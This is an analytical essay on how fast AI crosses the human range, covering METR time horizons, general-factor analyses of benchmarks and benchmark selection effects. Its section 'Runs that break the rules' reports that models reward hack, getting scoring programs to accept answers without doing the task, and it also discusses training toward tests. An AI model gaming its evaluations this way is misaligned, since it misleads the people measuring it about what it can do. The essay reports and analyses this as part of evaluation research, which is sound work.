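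The interval for Opus 4.6, 5.3 to 66 hours, covers more than three and a half doublings, or sixteen months of progress at the 131-day rate. It was therefore impossible to tell from the estimate alone whether the model was ahead of the trend or behind it. METR first published an estimate of 14.5 hours. In early March it corrected a mistake in regularization, a technique that keeps a fitted curve from taking extreme shapes, and by 5 March the estimate was about 12 hours. When METR added Mythos Preview to the chart in May, it also added a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite.

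These wide intervals affect the growth rate less than the horizons themselves. From GPT-4's four minutes in March 2023 to Mythos Preview's 16 hours in April 2026, the horizon doubled about every 4.7 months. Using the bottom of the interval for Mythos Preview, 8.5 hours, gives a doubling time of 5.3 months, and using the top, 55 hours, gives 3.8 months. An error of several hundred percent in either horizon changes the doubling time by less than a quarter, because nearly eight doublings separate the two models.

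More long tasks would help, but they are expensive to make and to time. Four people paid to spend two weeks each on one task would work 320 hours to add a single point to the chart. Cotra expected her colleagues to struggle to build similar tasks that could measure the best models through the end of 2026.

### Errors in the human times

The human times are less exact than they look on a chart. Nguyen and Fithian report that METR had no valid measured time for 29% of the tasks, for instance because too few people succeeded, and used an expert's estimate instead. Cotra adds that such estimates are more common among the long tasks, which matter most for measuring the newest models.

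METR's analysis treats each human time as exactly known. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the LessWrong user ErnestScribbler (29 November 2026), instead carries the uncertainty in those times through the calculation, including the failed attempts and the tasks that no person completed. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

The horizons were less stable. Their intervals widened by 14%, and counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, because METR normally averages only the times of successful attempts. If two people finish a task in three hours and two others give up after six, the task is harder than a mean of three hours suggests and should count as a longer task when a model solves it. A systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

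It is easy to see why the growth rate is more robust. Suppose that every human time is wrong by the same factor c. Every horizon is then wrong by c as well, and on a logarithmic scale

log₂(c × horizon) = log₂(c) + log₂(horizon)

The whole line moves up or down by log₂(c) doublings and keeps its slope. A factor of 2.3 shifts it by 1.2 doublings, which changes the date on which models reach any particular task length by about four months at the fastest reported rate, or eight at the slowest.

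An error in the recorded human times would change the estimated growth rate if it grew with the length of the task. ErnestScribbler suggests that METR may have given the harder tasks to stronger people, which the public data cannot rule out. Stronger people finish sooner, so the recorded times for long tasks would be too short for a typical professional, and the true growth would be faster than METR's figure. However, METR notes that its contractors lack the background knowledge that people have in their own jobs, so the recorded times are probably too long compared with ordinary work. If that handicap is greater on long tasks, which seems likely, the true growth is slower. Nobody has measured either effect well enough to say which is larger.

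### The shape of the curve

METR's formula assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for a model by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at Berkeley, tested this on METR's public data. They replaced the straight line in the formula with a spline, a smooth curve that can bend to fit the data, and estimated the difficulty of each of the 228 tasks.

The straight line fits well over most of the range but fails between 2 and 30 minutes, where difficulty hardly rises. A model that moves from three-minute to thirty-minute tasks has therefore improved much less than one that moves from thirty minutes to five hours, though METR's chart shows both as tenfold gains. The new curves also better predicted results on tasks held back from the fitting. Most of that improvement came from six models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, and for some of them the new estimate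 lies outside METR's original 95% interval.

This flat stretch helps explain why one version of GPT-4 had a horizon of nine minutes on one suite and four minutes on the other. A small change in the success rate moves the 50% point a long way when tasks of four and nine minutes are about equally hard.

Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth. Their statistical model also gives each language model an ability score that does not depend on converting difficulty into minutes, and after rescaling, these scores almost exactly match METR's published horizons. METR's chart therefore seems to be a good record of how fast ability rose, even where its labels in minutes are inaccurate.

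In a March 2026 METR research note, Alexander Barry examined METR's standard practice of giving each model its own slope β, which lets success fall off more steeply for some models than for others as tasks get longer. He found that a single slope for all models gives better predictions, and Nguyen and Fithian confirm this in eleven of their twelve tests. Barry also tried a separate flexible curve for each model, which did no better than the single slope. Nguyen and Fithian's flexible curve succeeds, probably because all the models share it.

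The choice matters a lot for the 80% horizons. In METR's February figures, Opus 4.6's 50% horizon of 14.5 hours is nearly fourteen times its 80% horizon of 63 minutes, while the ratio for GPT-5 is only five and a half. Read literally, this means Opus 4.6 was much more capable than GPT-5 but less consistent for its level. With GPT-5's slope and the same 50% horizon, Opus 4.6 would have an 80% horizon of 2.6 hours instead of about one. Part of the apparent lag in reliability may therefore result from fitting a separate slope for each model to few long tasks. In a February 2026 post that Nguyen and Fithian cite, Jonas Moss goes further and argues that the 80% horizons are wrong by about a factor of ten.

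Moss also argues that METR's data cannot distinguish between different paths of growth. When METR compared several curves for the period up to March 2025, an exponential fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbolic curve (one that rises ever more steeply toward a fixed date). METR has also seen no slowdown that would suggest a ceiling. But the comparison covers the years before growth sped up, and the drop in doubling time from seven months to four might be the early part of a steeper curve. The choice of curve has little effect on the record of past growth but a large effect on projections several years ahead.

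### Runs that break the rules

As models became more capable, METR had more trouble deciding what counts as a success. A model can get the scoring program to accept an answer without doing the task as intended, which researchers call reward hacking. METR searches for such runs with language models, keywords and manual checks, and several people review the flagged runs before METR settles the scores.

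METR's estimate of the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11 hours to over 270, depending on how METR scored the runs in which the model broke the rules. The higher figure is about 25 times the lower, a difference of 4.6 doublings, which would take more than a year even at the fastest reported rate of progress.

Both treatments are defensible. A model that cheats on a task has not shown that it can do the task, which is a reason to count a failure. But it may well have been able to do the work honestly, in which case a failure understates its ability. With either treatment, the error probably differs between models. GPT-4, with a time horizon of four minutes, could hardly cheat its way through a ten-hour task, and newer models may cheat more often or more cleverly. Unlike a constant error in the human times, this error can change the doubling time, so it threatens the recent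 part of the trend more than the wide intervals do.

### How long the crossing takes at these rates

A time horizon allows a direct calculation of how long a crossing takes:

crossing time = doubling time × log₂(longest task / shortest task)

If the range runs from one-minute tasks to 2,000-hour tasks, which take about a year of full-time work, it spans a factor of 120,000, or about 17 doublings. The last column starts from the 16 hours that METR estimated for Mythos Preview in the spring of 2026.

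| Doubling time | Growth per year | One minute to 2,000 hours | 16 hours to 2,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months (2019 to 2025) | 3.3-fold | 9.8 years | 4.1 years |
| 131 days (since 2023, January 2026 revision) | 7-fold | 6.1 years | 2.5 years |
| 3.6 months (reported for the November 2026 update) | 10-fold | 5.1 years | 2.1 years |

Models reached a one-minute horizon around the middle of 2022, between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. At the fastest reported rate, they would reach 2,000 hours in the spring of 2028, about six years later. Crossing the same range in one month, as in Scott Alexander's story of the cow, would require the horizon to double every 1.8 days. Crossing it in the two years that Yudkowsky's core argument allows would require a doubling every 43 days, about two and a half times as fast as the fastest reported rate.

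The result depends on where the human range begins. Few people would call a system human-level because it can do one-minute tasks, so a defender of the fast-crossing argument could reasonably choose a later starting point. Going from one-hour tasks to 2,000-hour tasks takes 11 doublings, or 6.4 years at the slowest rate (seven months per doubling) and 3.3 years at the fastest (3.6 months). If the human range starts only when a model can do a week's work by itself, fewer than six doublings remain. They would take a little over three years at the slowest rate and 20 months at the fastest, which is within Yudkowsky's two years but still far longer than weeks.

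Cotra doubts that the very long tasks at the upper end of the scale are a distinct kind of work. Fixing one bug is hard to divide among several people, because each action depends on what the last one revealed. A month-long software project is much easier to divide, and a project of several person-years nearly always consists of smaller pieces. METR already applies this reasoning to short tasks, counting a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as one-hour tasks rather than one very long task.

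If all long projects could be split up in this way, a model that could reliably do 80-hour tasks could keep progressing on a project of any size, with some copies managing and others doing the parts. The range would then end at about 80 hours, and models starting from 16 hours would get there in eight months at the fastest rate. Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, because dividing a six-month project so cleanly that nobody needs to understand the whole might take two months. Still, she expects it to work for a surprisingly large class of software projects, so 2,000 hours is better read as a generous upper end than as a threshold models must reach.

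The distance from one minute to 2,000 hours is also different from the distance between a weak person and the best expert. METR's chart doesn't plot people, because METR uses them to time the tasks. ErnestScribbler's figure for the spread between people allows a crude estimate of the human range. If slow professionals take 2.3 times as long as typical ones, and quick professionals are faster by the same factor, slow professionals take about five times as long as quick ones. That is about 2.4 doublings, or 9 to 17 months at the rates in the table. The estimate leaves out untrained people and the very best, so the full human range in programming should be wider. It also assumes that differences in speed can stand for differences in ability, which is only partly true. But it gives a much shorter crossing time than the usual calculation, close to the year and a half that models took on GPQA's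 graduate science questions.

Five to ten years is therefore a fair answer to a claim about the full span of human tasks, from trivial ones to year-long projects. It is a weaker answer to someone who cares about the gap between an ordinary professional and an outstanding one, which may take a year or two to cross at current rates, though even that is far longer than hours or weeks.

All these projections assume that the doubling time stays constant and that horizons on cleanly scored tasks carry over to ordinary work. The second assumption is doubtful, since Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, reports far shorter horizons from inside OpenAI and Google. The figures also mainly cover software. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to areas such as self-driving and computer use, and found similar exponential growth but very different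 absolute horizons. Models will therefore cross the human range at different dates in different fields.

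## Do many skills rise together because of one general ability?

Language models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on the others. In recent studies, a single number per model accounts for between half and nine tenths of the differences in scores. Some of this pattern arises because newer models are better at nearly everything, but most of it remains when researchers remove the effect of release date. It is still unclear whether the pattern comes from one general ability or from a great deal of separate training, and benchmark scores would look much the same either way.

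The reply's second premise is that language models improved on many tasks at once. This counts against the fast-crossing argument only if a single general ability improved and raised many skills together. If developers instead trained mathematics, programming and medicine separately, each with its own data, and combined the results in one model, the record would consist of many narrow crossings that happened to occur in the same years. Defenders of the argument could then discount them, as they can discount chess.

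### How researchers extract a general factor

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. He proposed that a single quantity, g, underlies performance on all of them. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) notes that one factor typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the variance in human test scores, and applies the idea to language models, with models in place of people.

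1. Put the scores in a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. Rescale every column to the same average and spread, so that no benchmark counts for more than another.
2. Calculate the correlation between each pair of columns.
3. Find the weighted sum of the columns that varies most from model to model. This is the first principal component. If all its weights are positive, a model with a high value is good at everything, and the component is a general factor.
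4. Divide the variance of that component by the total variance of the columns.
5. Repeat the calculation on random tables of the same size, to see how many components are larger than chance would produce.

Factor analysis, a closely related method, first sets aside the part of each score that is specific to one benchmark, so its percentages often refer only to the variance that benchmarks share.

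The share in step 4 is mostly a restatement of the average correlation. If every pair among K benchmarks has the same correlation r, then

share of the first component = (1 + (K − 1) × r) / K

Five unrelated benchmarks give 20%, and five with correlations of 0.71 give 77%.

A first component with a large share of the variance does not show that the models have one ability. Krakauer recounts the psychologist Godfrey Thomson's 1916 objection that a general factor also appears when tests draw on overlapping sets of small skills. If there were 100 unrelated skills and each benchmark depended on a random 80 of them, two benchmarks would share 64 skills on average, so their scores would correlate at 64/80, or 0.8. The first component of five such benchmarks would have 84% of the variance. This factor would summarize the scores well, but no single ability would cause it.

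### The formula behind the Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) starts from the other end. It assumes that each model has one capability number, and the test of the assumption is how well these numbers reproduce the scores. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method, which borrows from the theory of school exams:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

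C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is a slope that measures how sharply scores on that benchmark change with capability. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty.

The method can link models that have not been run on the same benchmarks. For example, suppose nobody has run model X on the hard benchmark or model Z on the easy one.

| Model | Capability | Easy benchmark | Medium benchmark | Hard benchmark |
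|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0 | 50% | 12% | Not run; formula gives 12% |
| Y | 1 | 88% | 50% | 27% |
| Z | 2 | Not run; formula gives 98% | 88% | 50% |

The capabilities come out of the scores. Turned round, the formula reads

ln(score / (1 − score)) = α(C − D)

We can set the easy benchmark's difficulty to 0 and its slope to 2. The left side of the formula is 0 for X's 50% and about 2 for Y's 88%, so X has capability 0 and Y has capability 1. On the medium benchmark, the left side is −2 for X and 0 for Y, so that benchmark has difficulty 1 and slope 2. Z's 88% there gives Z a capability of 2. The scores of Y and Z on the hard benchmark give it a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 1, and the formula can now predict the two missing scores. If X scored 40% on the hard benchmark instead of the predicted 12%, one number would not be enough to describe X.

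Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible scores. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the formula accounted for 81% of the variation on average. The fit is good for such a simple formula, but there are exceptions. Anthropic's Claude models did better than expected from their capability number on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, and worse on a benchmark that tests identifying where a photograph was taken.

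### Why a straight line on the index proves little

The units are arbitrary. If we multiply all the capabilities and difficulties in the example by ten, add 100, and divide the slopes by ten, the capabilities of X, Y and Z become 100, 110 and 120, but every score stays the same. Epoch AI chose its units so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 is at 150.

That change at least keeps equal steps equal. Another one, which fits the scores just as well, does not. Write x for e^C and d for e^D, and the formula becomes

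score = x^α / (x^α + d^α)

On the x scale the three models stand at 1, 2.7 and 7.4, so the step from Y to Z is 2.7 times the step from X to Y. Progress that was steady on the original scale speeds up on this one, although no model's score on any benchmark has changed. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that the intervals on the index come from modelling assumptions, as they do with IQ. The data also don't determine which curve to use. When Ho and colleagues replaced the S-curve with a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, the line fitted equally well.

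Even if we accept the standard scale, a steady rise in capability need not have steady effects. In the example, the first step adds 38 points on the easy benchmark and the second adds 10. Task length instead grows by more with each step. When Epoch AI launched the index, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly a doubling of METR's time horizon, so a model 15 points higher could do tasks about eight times as long. In the paper's original units, the best models gained 0.55 a year, which corresponds to about a 7.6-fold yearly increase in time horizon.

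People's impressions of progress match neither scale. Ho and colleagues estimate that the step from an early version of GPT-3 to GPT-4 was about 0.6 units and the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 about 1.0, though many users found the second less impressive. They suggest that the many releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 made the change harder to notice, and warn that the early estimates rest on few scores. The index is good evidence about which model is ahead and whether the pace has changed on a given scale, but the reply's claim that progress is gradual needs support from dated results on actual tasks.

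### How much one factor explains

*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) reviews the history of this question. Burnell and colleagues (2023) found three factors among 29 models and 27 tasks. Ilić and Gignac (2024) found a strong general factor among 591 models and 12 tests, and it correlated at about 0.6 with the number of parameters. Ruan and colleagues (2024) used a few such components to predict how models would do on other tasks. The number of factors depends partly on the rule for when to stop counting. Maimon and colleagues (2026) found eight factors among 60 models and 44 benchmarks, using a looser rule than the comparison with random tables.

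Later analyses cover more recent models. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (late 2025) looks for what the first component leaves unexplained in the index's data. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) and Zhu both use scores from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026) uses scores gathered from company announcements and public rankings.

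| Analysis | Models | Benchmarks | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Those with at least 8 scores | Released since 2023 | First component: about half |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | One factor: 75% |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | First component: 79% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | First component: 90% |
| Zeng and Papailiopoulos | 84 | 133 | Two factors: over 90% |

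The percentages are only roughly comparable. Krakauer's benchmarks are all short questions or small programs. Epoch AI's include operating a computer, watching videos and playing a factory-building game, which probably explains much of why its percentage is lower. Zeng and Papailiopoulos had scores for only 23% of the cells in their table, and calculated their percentage from the largest blocks with no missing scores.

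Factors beyond the first explain only a little more. Epoch AI's second component is barely larger than chance would produce. Models score high on it if they are good at working through tasks on a computer and poor at vision and advanced mathematics. Epoch AI calls it "Claudiness" because the five highest-scoring models were all versions of Claude. Zhu predicted scores on each benchmark from scores on the other eleven. Three factors predicted held-out scores better than one, but the gain was under 4% of the variance for the four benchmarks that imitate paid work, and it reversed with a different family of prediction methods. Those four benchmarks did not form a factor of their own.

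In practice, a few of a model's scores largely predict the rest. Zeng and Papailiopoulos gave their program five scores for each of 27 newly released models, and it predicted their other scores using older models' results. The typical error was 4.8 percentage points. The predictions are impressive, but they would also work if every company trained the same skills separately and in the same proportions.

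### Models from different years

Two skills that both rise over time will correlate across models of different years even if they have nothing to do with each other. Epoch AI reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks, but warns that models released years apart will rank the same way on almost any benchmark.

The effect can be very large. Take five unrelated skills that each rise by 10 points a year, and equal numbers of models from five successive years. Among models of the same year, let each score scatter with a standard deviation of 5 points, independently of the other scores. The variance of five successive years is 2, so the trend contributes a variance of 10² × 2 = 200, while the scatter contributes 5² = 25. Then

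correlation between any two skills = 200 / (200 + 25) = 0.89

With five invented benchmarks, the first component explains 91% of the variance. Krakauer's raw figure for five real benchmarks is 90%. A share that high is therefore no evidence that skills are connected before the trend is removed. Removing the trend from the invented data would reduce the correlations to zero and the share to 20%.

Removing the time trend from the real data leaves most of the factor in place. Krakauer fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time and kept only how far each model lay above or below it. The lines accounted for between 47% and 72% of the variance. The remainders still had an average correlation of 0.71 across benchmarks, and the first component accounted for 77% of their variance. When Zhu made the same adjustment on the larger sample, the leading factor's share of common variance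 fell from 74.5% to about 60%. This was just under the 15-point drop that Zhu had set in advance as the threshold for a substantial date effect.

Krakauer also analysed separate periods, using four benchmarks. The first component explained 92% of the variance among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% among seven from the next six months, and 64% among four later ones. He reads the fall as a sign that models are becoming more specialised, but acknowledges that four models are too few to confirm this. The 64% is very weak evidence for it, because with four models and four unrelated benchmarks the first component would explain roughly 60% by chance. The 92% is more informative, because with eight models the figure expected by chance is only about half.

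His other evidence for specialisation is that most correlations between benchmarks turn negative once he subtracts the general factor, with an average of −0.24. But subtracting a factor that weighs five benchmarks about equally forces the average to about −1/4, whatever the models are like, so only the differences between pairs could be evidence of specialisation. After the subtraction, contest mathematics still correlated with graduate science, and school arithmetic with writing short programs. This pattern is plausible but rests on 19 models.

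Models of the same date still differ in how much their developers spent on them. GPT-4 came out four months before Llama 2 70B Chat, a much smaller model from Meta, yet GPT-4 scores 58 on Krakauer's scale from 0 to 100 and Llama 2 scores 0. There is less reason to remove the effect of size than the effect of date, because size is a different kind of common cause. If a developer only makes a model larger and it gets better at law, chemistry and programming, then a single change has improved many skills, and the reply depends on this being possible.

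Evidence on size is mixed. *BenchScope* (2026) examines a public ranking of 4,576 openly available models on six benchmarks and finds that all fifteen pairs of benchmarks correlate positively. The correlations remain positive after adjusting for size, though the one between contest mathematics and MuSR, a set of long reasoning puzzles, falls from about 0.5 to 0.32. In a selected group of 188 of these models, the same two benchmarks correlate at −0.63 after the adjustment, so models that are better at one tend to be worse at the other. The general factor therefore describes a population of models, and choosing different models can weaken it or even reverse it for some skills.

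### Time horizons in other fields

Another way to look at breadth is METR's comparison of fields, which uses units that are easier to interpret. In July 2025 METR estimated time horizons from nine existing benchmarks and from data on Tesla's self-driving software.

| Field | 50% time horizon in 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| Science questions, contest mathematics, programming | 50 to 200 minutes or more | Doubling every 2 to 6 months |
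| Operating a computer or website | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Self-driving | Measured by a different method | Doubling about every 20 months |

Growth was exponential or slightly faster in every field METR could measure. A fiftyfold gap is 5.6 doublings, so at one doubling every four months, computer use was just under two years behind. Part of this gap may have come from clumsy tools. On OSWorld, one of the computer-use benchmarks, inaccurate mouse clicks accounted for 75% of the failures its developers examined.

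Calling the growth "similar" is generous, since a horizon that doubles every two months grows 64-fold in a year, while one that doubles every six months grows fourfold. The estimates are also rough. Many of the benchmarks had no human timings, so METR estimated how long the tasks take people. Where only an overall percentage was available, it assumed that success falls off with task length as steeply as in its own suite. The method did not work at all for video understanding, because long videos were hardly more difficult for models than short ones.

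Very different skill levels and growth rates are compatible with one general ability, because the formula behind the index allows benchmarks to differ in difficulty and slope. But if there is a single ability, every field should speed up together when it starts to grow faster. Epoch AI's separate finding that the recent acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics fits poorly with this. Answers in those fields are easy to check automatically, which makes the fields the easiest to improve by reinforcement learning.

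Self-driving, by contrast, is weak evidence that language models' skills have something in common. Tesla's software, which was built separately, improved far more slowly than the language models did. If the models' skills were unrelated, it would be a little surprising for most of them to improve so much faster than Tesla's software. But driving may be harder to improve, and it is only one case.

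### Training skill by skill

The rival explanation is that many skills rise together because developers work on many skills. The machine-learning researcher Andrew Ng describes how this happens in *Large Language Models Are General — But Not That General*. The first language models were far more general than earlier programs because they learned from the public web, which covers a vast range of subjects. Progress became more laborious after developers had used nearly all of that text. To make a model better at one programming language or one area of finance, they find or generate data for that field, then clean it, remove duplicates and rephrase it. To teach a model to use a web browser, they build simulated websites where it can repeatedly practise a narrow set of tasks.

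Ng's comparison with people is the strongest part of his case. A person has read a tiny fraction of what a model has, and has practised far less on computers, yet adapts to a much wider range of tasks. If models had the same kind of general ability, developers should not need to build a practice environment for each job. However, the fact that developers buy data for a skill does not show that the benefits stay within that skill, since a student who hires a mathematics tutor may also get better at physics.

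Epoch AI calls the two possibilities the "deep" and the "contingent" world. In the deep world, developers can only raise one underlying ability, and all other skills improve with it. In the contingent world, each skill takes unrelated work, and developers do all of it because customers want models that can do everything. Both worlds produce a large general factor. Epoch AI counts Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic had concentrated on programming and its models were not exceptional at advanced mathematics. A year later, Claude helped to produce the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that the Lean and Mathlib communities certified. That weakness has evidently gone, but outsiders cannot tell whether Claude's mathematics improved through general progress or because Anthropic trained for it.

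Ho and colleagues estimated models' capabilities separately from benchmarks that at least one major developer had reported in its own announcements and from benchmarks that none had. If developers had mainly trained for the benchmarks they advertise, models should look much stronger on the first group. They looked stronger by only 0.12 units, less than three months of progress, which could easily be chance. This is evidence against narrow training for particular tests. It is weaker evidence against separate training of whole skills, because a company that buys programming data will also improve its models' scores on programming benchmarks it never mentions.

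Epoch AI suggests looking for a benchmark that tests something unusual and checking whether scores on it rise with the general factor. This is difficult because nobody outside the companies knows what the models were trained on, so outsiders can't tell what would count as unusual. People also tend to notice new benchmarks on which the best models do badly, which is part of the larger question of how benchmarks are chosen.

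An experiment would be more decisive than any correlation. A developer could take copies of one model, give each copy extra training in a different skill, and measure all the other skills before and after. If one general ability drives the skills, the copy trained on mathematics would also improve at law and medicine, whereas if developers raised each skill separately, it would improve only at mathematics. Spending records would help as well. If each skill rose when its own budget rose and stalled when the money went elsewhere, developers' spending would explain most of the breadth.

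Skills have probably risen together partly because of one general ability and partly because of targeted training, in a mix that has changed over time. Up to about 2023, training on ordinary web text improved language models at tasks that had previously needed specialised programs, and even Ng accepts that this made them general. The high share among models from 2023 and early 2024 is consistent with this. Later, reasoning models and purpose-built practice environments brought most of the progress from the middle of the human range to the expert level. The reply's claim of broad progress is therefore strongest for the lower part of the range and weakest near the top, where the crossing should be quickest according to the fast-crossing argument.

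## Does the choice of benchmarks make progress look gradual and human-like?

The choice of benchmarks partly explains why progress looks human-like, but it explains very little of why progress looks gradual. People who build benchmarks pick tasks that current models can almost do and that human experts can already do, so the best models' scores usually fall between failure and expert level. But models also improved gradually on tests whose questions stayed the same for years. If models had crossed the human range in a few weeks, no choice of questions could have made that look like years of gradual improvement.

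### How tasks get into a benchmark

A question helps to compare models only if some of them get it right and others get it wrong. If five out of ten models answer it correctly, it separates 25 of the 45 possible pairs. If nine do, it separates only nine pairs, and if all ten do, or none, it separates no pairs at all. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, express the idea as a formula:

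usefulness of a question = φ(difficulty − capability) × (1 − exposure)

Capability is that of the best current models. The curve φ peaks at zero, where difficulty and capability match. Exposure runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well developers or their models already know the question. As models improve, the useful questions get harder at the same pace, so a builder who follows this rule will produce a test with middling scores whether ability has risen a little or a lot since the last test.

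Some benchmark builders say openly that they judge a new test by how current models score on it. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends that the best models score between 0.1% and 10% when a test is released, and considers it useless if they already score 80%. In *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) cite the best model's score of 12% as a sign that their new benchmark is good.

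Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) has the best-documented filter for removing questions that models can already answer. It contains 2,500 questions in over a hundred subjects, written by nearly a thousand experts. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes how the organisers tested each proposed question on several leading models and rejected it if the models could answer it. They logged over 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions reached human reviewers. The first published scores ranged from 2.7% for GPT-4o to 13.4% for o3-mini, and Phan and colleagues attribute these low scores partly to the design.

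This kind of filter can also make the next models look better than they are. Suppose two models each solve half of a large pool of questions and their mistakes are unrelated. If the organisers keep only the questions the first model fails, the first scores 0% on the finished test and the second scores 50%, although they are equally able. Real models share many of their mistakes, so the effect on HLE was surely smaller, but some of the early rise in scores probably came from new models failing on different questions, which makes progress look faster than it was.

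The filter also lets through faulty questions, because a model that answers correctly is marked wrong when the answer key is wrong. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) found that 16 of 99 closely reviewed HLE physics questions had reference answers that were incorrect or physically impossible. If about 19% of attempts passed the filter, as the figures of 13,000 and 70,000 suggest, and every faulty question passed, a fault rate of 3% among the proposed questions would rise to 16% among those that passed. This calculation is rough, since several attempts may concern the same question and reviewers later removed some of the faults. But on those 99 questions a perfect physicist would score about 84%, and a model whose score levelled off there might already be answering every valid question correctly.

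Builders also replace tests once models do too well on them. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) released a new version of its nine-benchmark index, only nine months after the last major one. It replaced HLE with HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions. *Intelligence Benchmarking* also lists GPQA Diamond and three well-known mathematics and general-knowledge tests as retired. On the seven current benchmarks with simple percentage scores, the best model scores between 33% and 78%. A reader who looked only at such an index each year would always find the best models scoring about halfway up the scale.

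CritPt, one of the nine, has 70 research-level physics questions, but Artificial Analysis left out the 30 that seven leading models had solved in all five attempts. On the other 40, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scores 72% and the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 45%. If both can also solve the 30 easy questions, they would score about 84% and 69% on the full set. In that case, leaving out the easy questions lowers Astra's score by about 12 points and widens the gap between the two models from about 15 points to 27.

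Benchmark tasks also tend to be short and easy to mark. HLE prohibits open-ended questions. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) lists the usual criteria for a reasoning test: it is text-only, it is simple to grade, experts can do it in several hours, and they still do better than AI. Because of the last criterion, models start below human experts on nearly every new test. The other criteria exclude most of what people do at work. When Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work, none met the standard for employees.

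### Skills far above and far below the human range

Together, these habits keep the difficulty of most tests between what models can nearly do and what the best experts can do. Somebody has to know the answers, so few questions are too hard for every expert. Skills outside this range rarely appear on charts that compare AI with people.

Models are far above the human range at recalling facts. On HLE-Diamond, however, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scores 78% on reasoning questions and only 58% on knowledge questions, which makes knowledge look like its weaker side. This is probably because of how the questions were chosen. The original exam asks, for instance, how many paired tendons a certain small bone supports in hummingbirds, and its organisers had removed questions that earlier models could answer. Artificial Analysis likewise removed questions that models had mastered from its own test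 of factual knowledge. Models would score far above every human on a test of ordinary facts from a hundred subjects, so researchers would learn little from running it again.

Machines remain far below people at other skills. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that robots succeed at only 12% of real household tasks, and that the best model read analogue clocks correctly 50.1% of the time, compared with 90.1% for people. Benchmarks include hardly any projects that take a person a year, since even METR has too few tasks longer than a day.

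A few researchers select tasks in the opposite direction from HLE. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) collects 544 tasks that are easy for people and on which a failure by a leading model would be surprising, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture without steam rising from them. The top five models get 96% to 98% right on single tries, but they average 85.8% when they have to be right every time over repeated tries and close variants of the same task. Models from the same year can therefore look worse than a child or better than most professors, depending on which tasks researchers select.

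The reply's third premise, that language models stayed for years at levels comparable to people, is therefore true of a selected set of tasks. On GPQA, researchers tested people on the same questions, and a model that scored 50% was better than the skilled outsiders and worse than the specialists. A model with the abilities of a mouse could not have got that result on any selection of questions. But the large number of tests with such results is poor evidence that models would show the same pattern on a typical human skill, because benchmark builders looked for tasks of this kind.

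### Training towards the test

Developers train their models for the benchmarks they know people watch. The *AI Index Report* describes accusations, which Meta disputed, that the company had used special variants of Llama 4 to climb a public ranking and might have trained on test questions. Riemer and Peter (2026), in *AI is failing 'Humanity's Last Exam'*, compare training for benchmarks to cramming. The best score on Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) had risen to 38.3% within about a year, and they take this to show only that models had become better at HLE's kind of question.

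Memorizing test answers can't explain all of the progress, since the problems of the 2025 Mathematical Olympiad were new and no test with an answer key included the Riemann hypothesis. To whatever extent models do memorize answers, their scores rise faster than their underlying skill, and they seem to reach expert level earlier than they would on new questions. This makes the crossing of the human range look faster, so it doesn't support the suspicion that gradual progress is an illusion.

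### A toy model of a slow and a fast crossing

"Gradual" and "near human level" are separate observations, and a small model shows which of them selection could produce. Let the human range be 6 units wide, and let each benchmark cover 2 units, from the level where models score almost nothing to the level where they score almost everything. Builders replace each test as soon as models have used it up. Then

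life of a benchmark = width of the benchmark / speed of progress

Crossing the human range takes three consecutive tests at any speed. The last row of the table assumes that a new leading model comes out every three months.

| | Progress of 1 unit a year | Progress of 24 units a year |
|---|---|---|
| Life of each test | 2 years | 1 month |
| Time to cross the human range | 6 years | 3 months |
| New leading models inside the range | About 24 | About 1 |

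In both columns, there is always a test on which the best model gets a middling score, and during the crossing that test lies within the human range. Someone who saw the scores without dates could not tell the two worlds apart. Choosing tests with middling scores can therefore make AI look near human level at either speed.

Dated scores on the first test make it easy to tell slow progress from fast, even if the test is later replaced. Slow progress appears as two years of small steps, whereas fast progress takes models from almost no correct answers to almost all of them on the same questions within a month, most likely between one release and the next.

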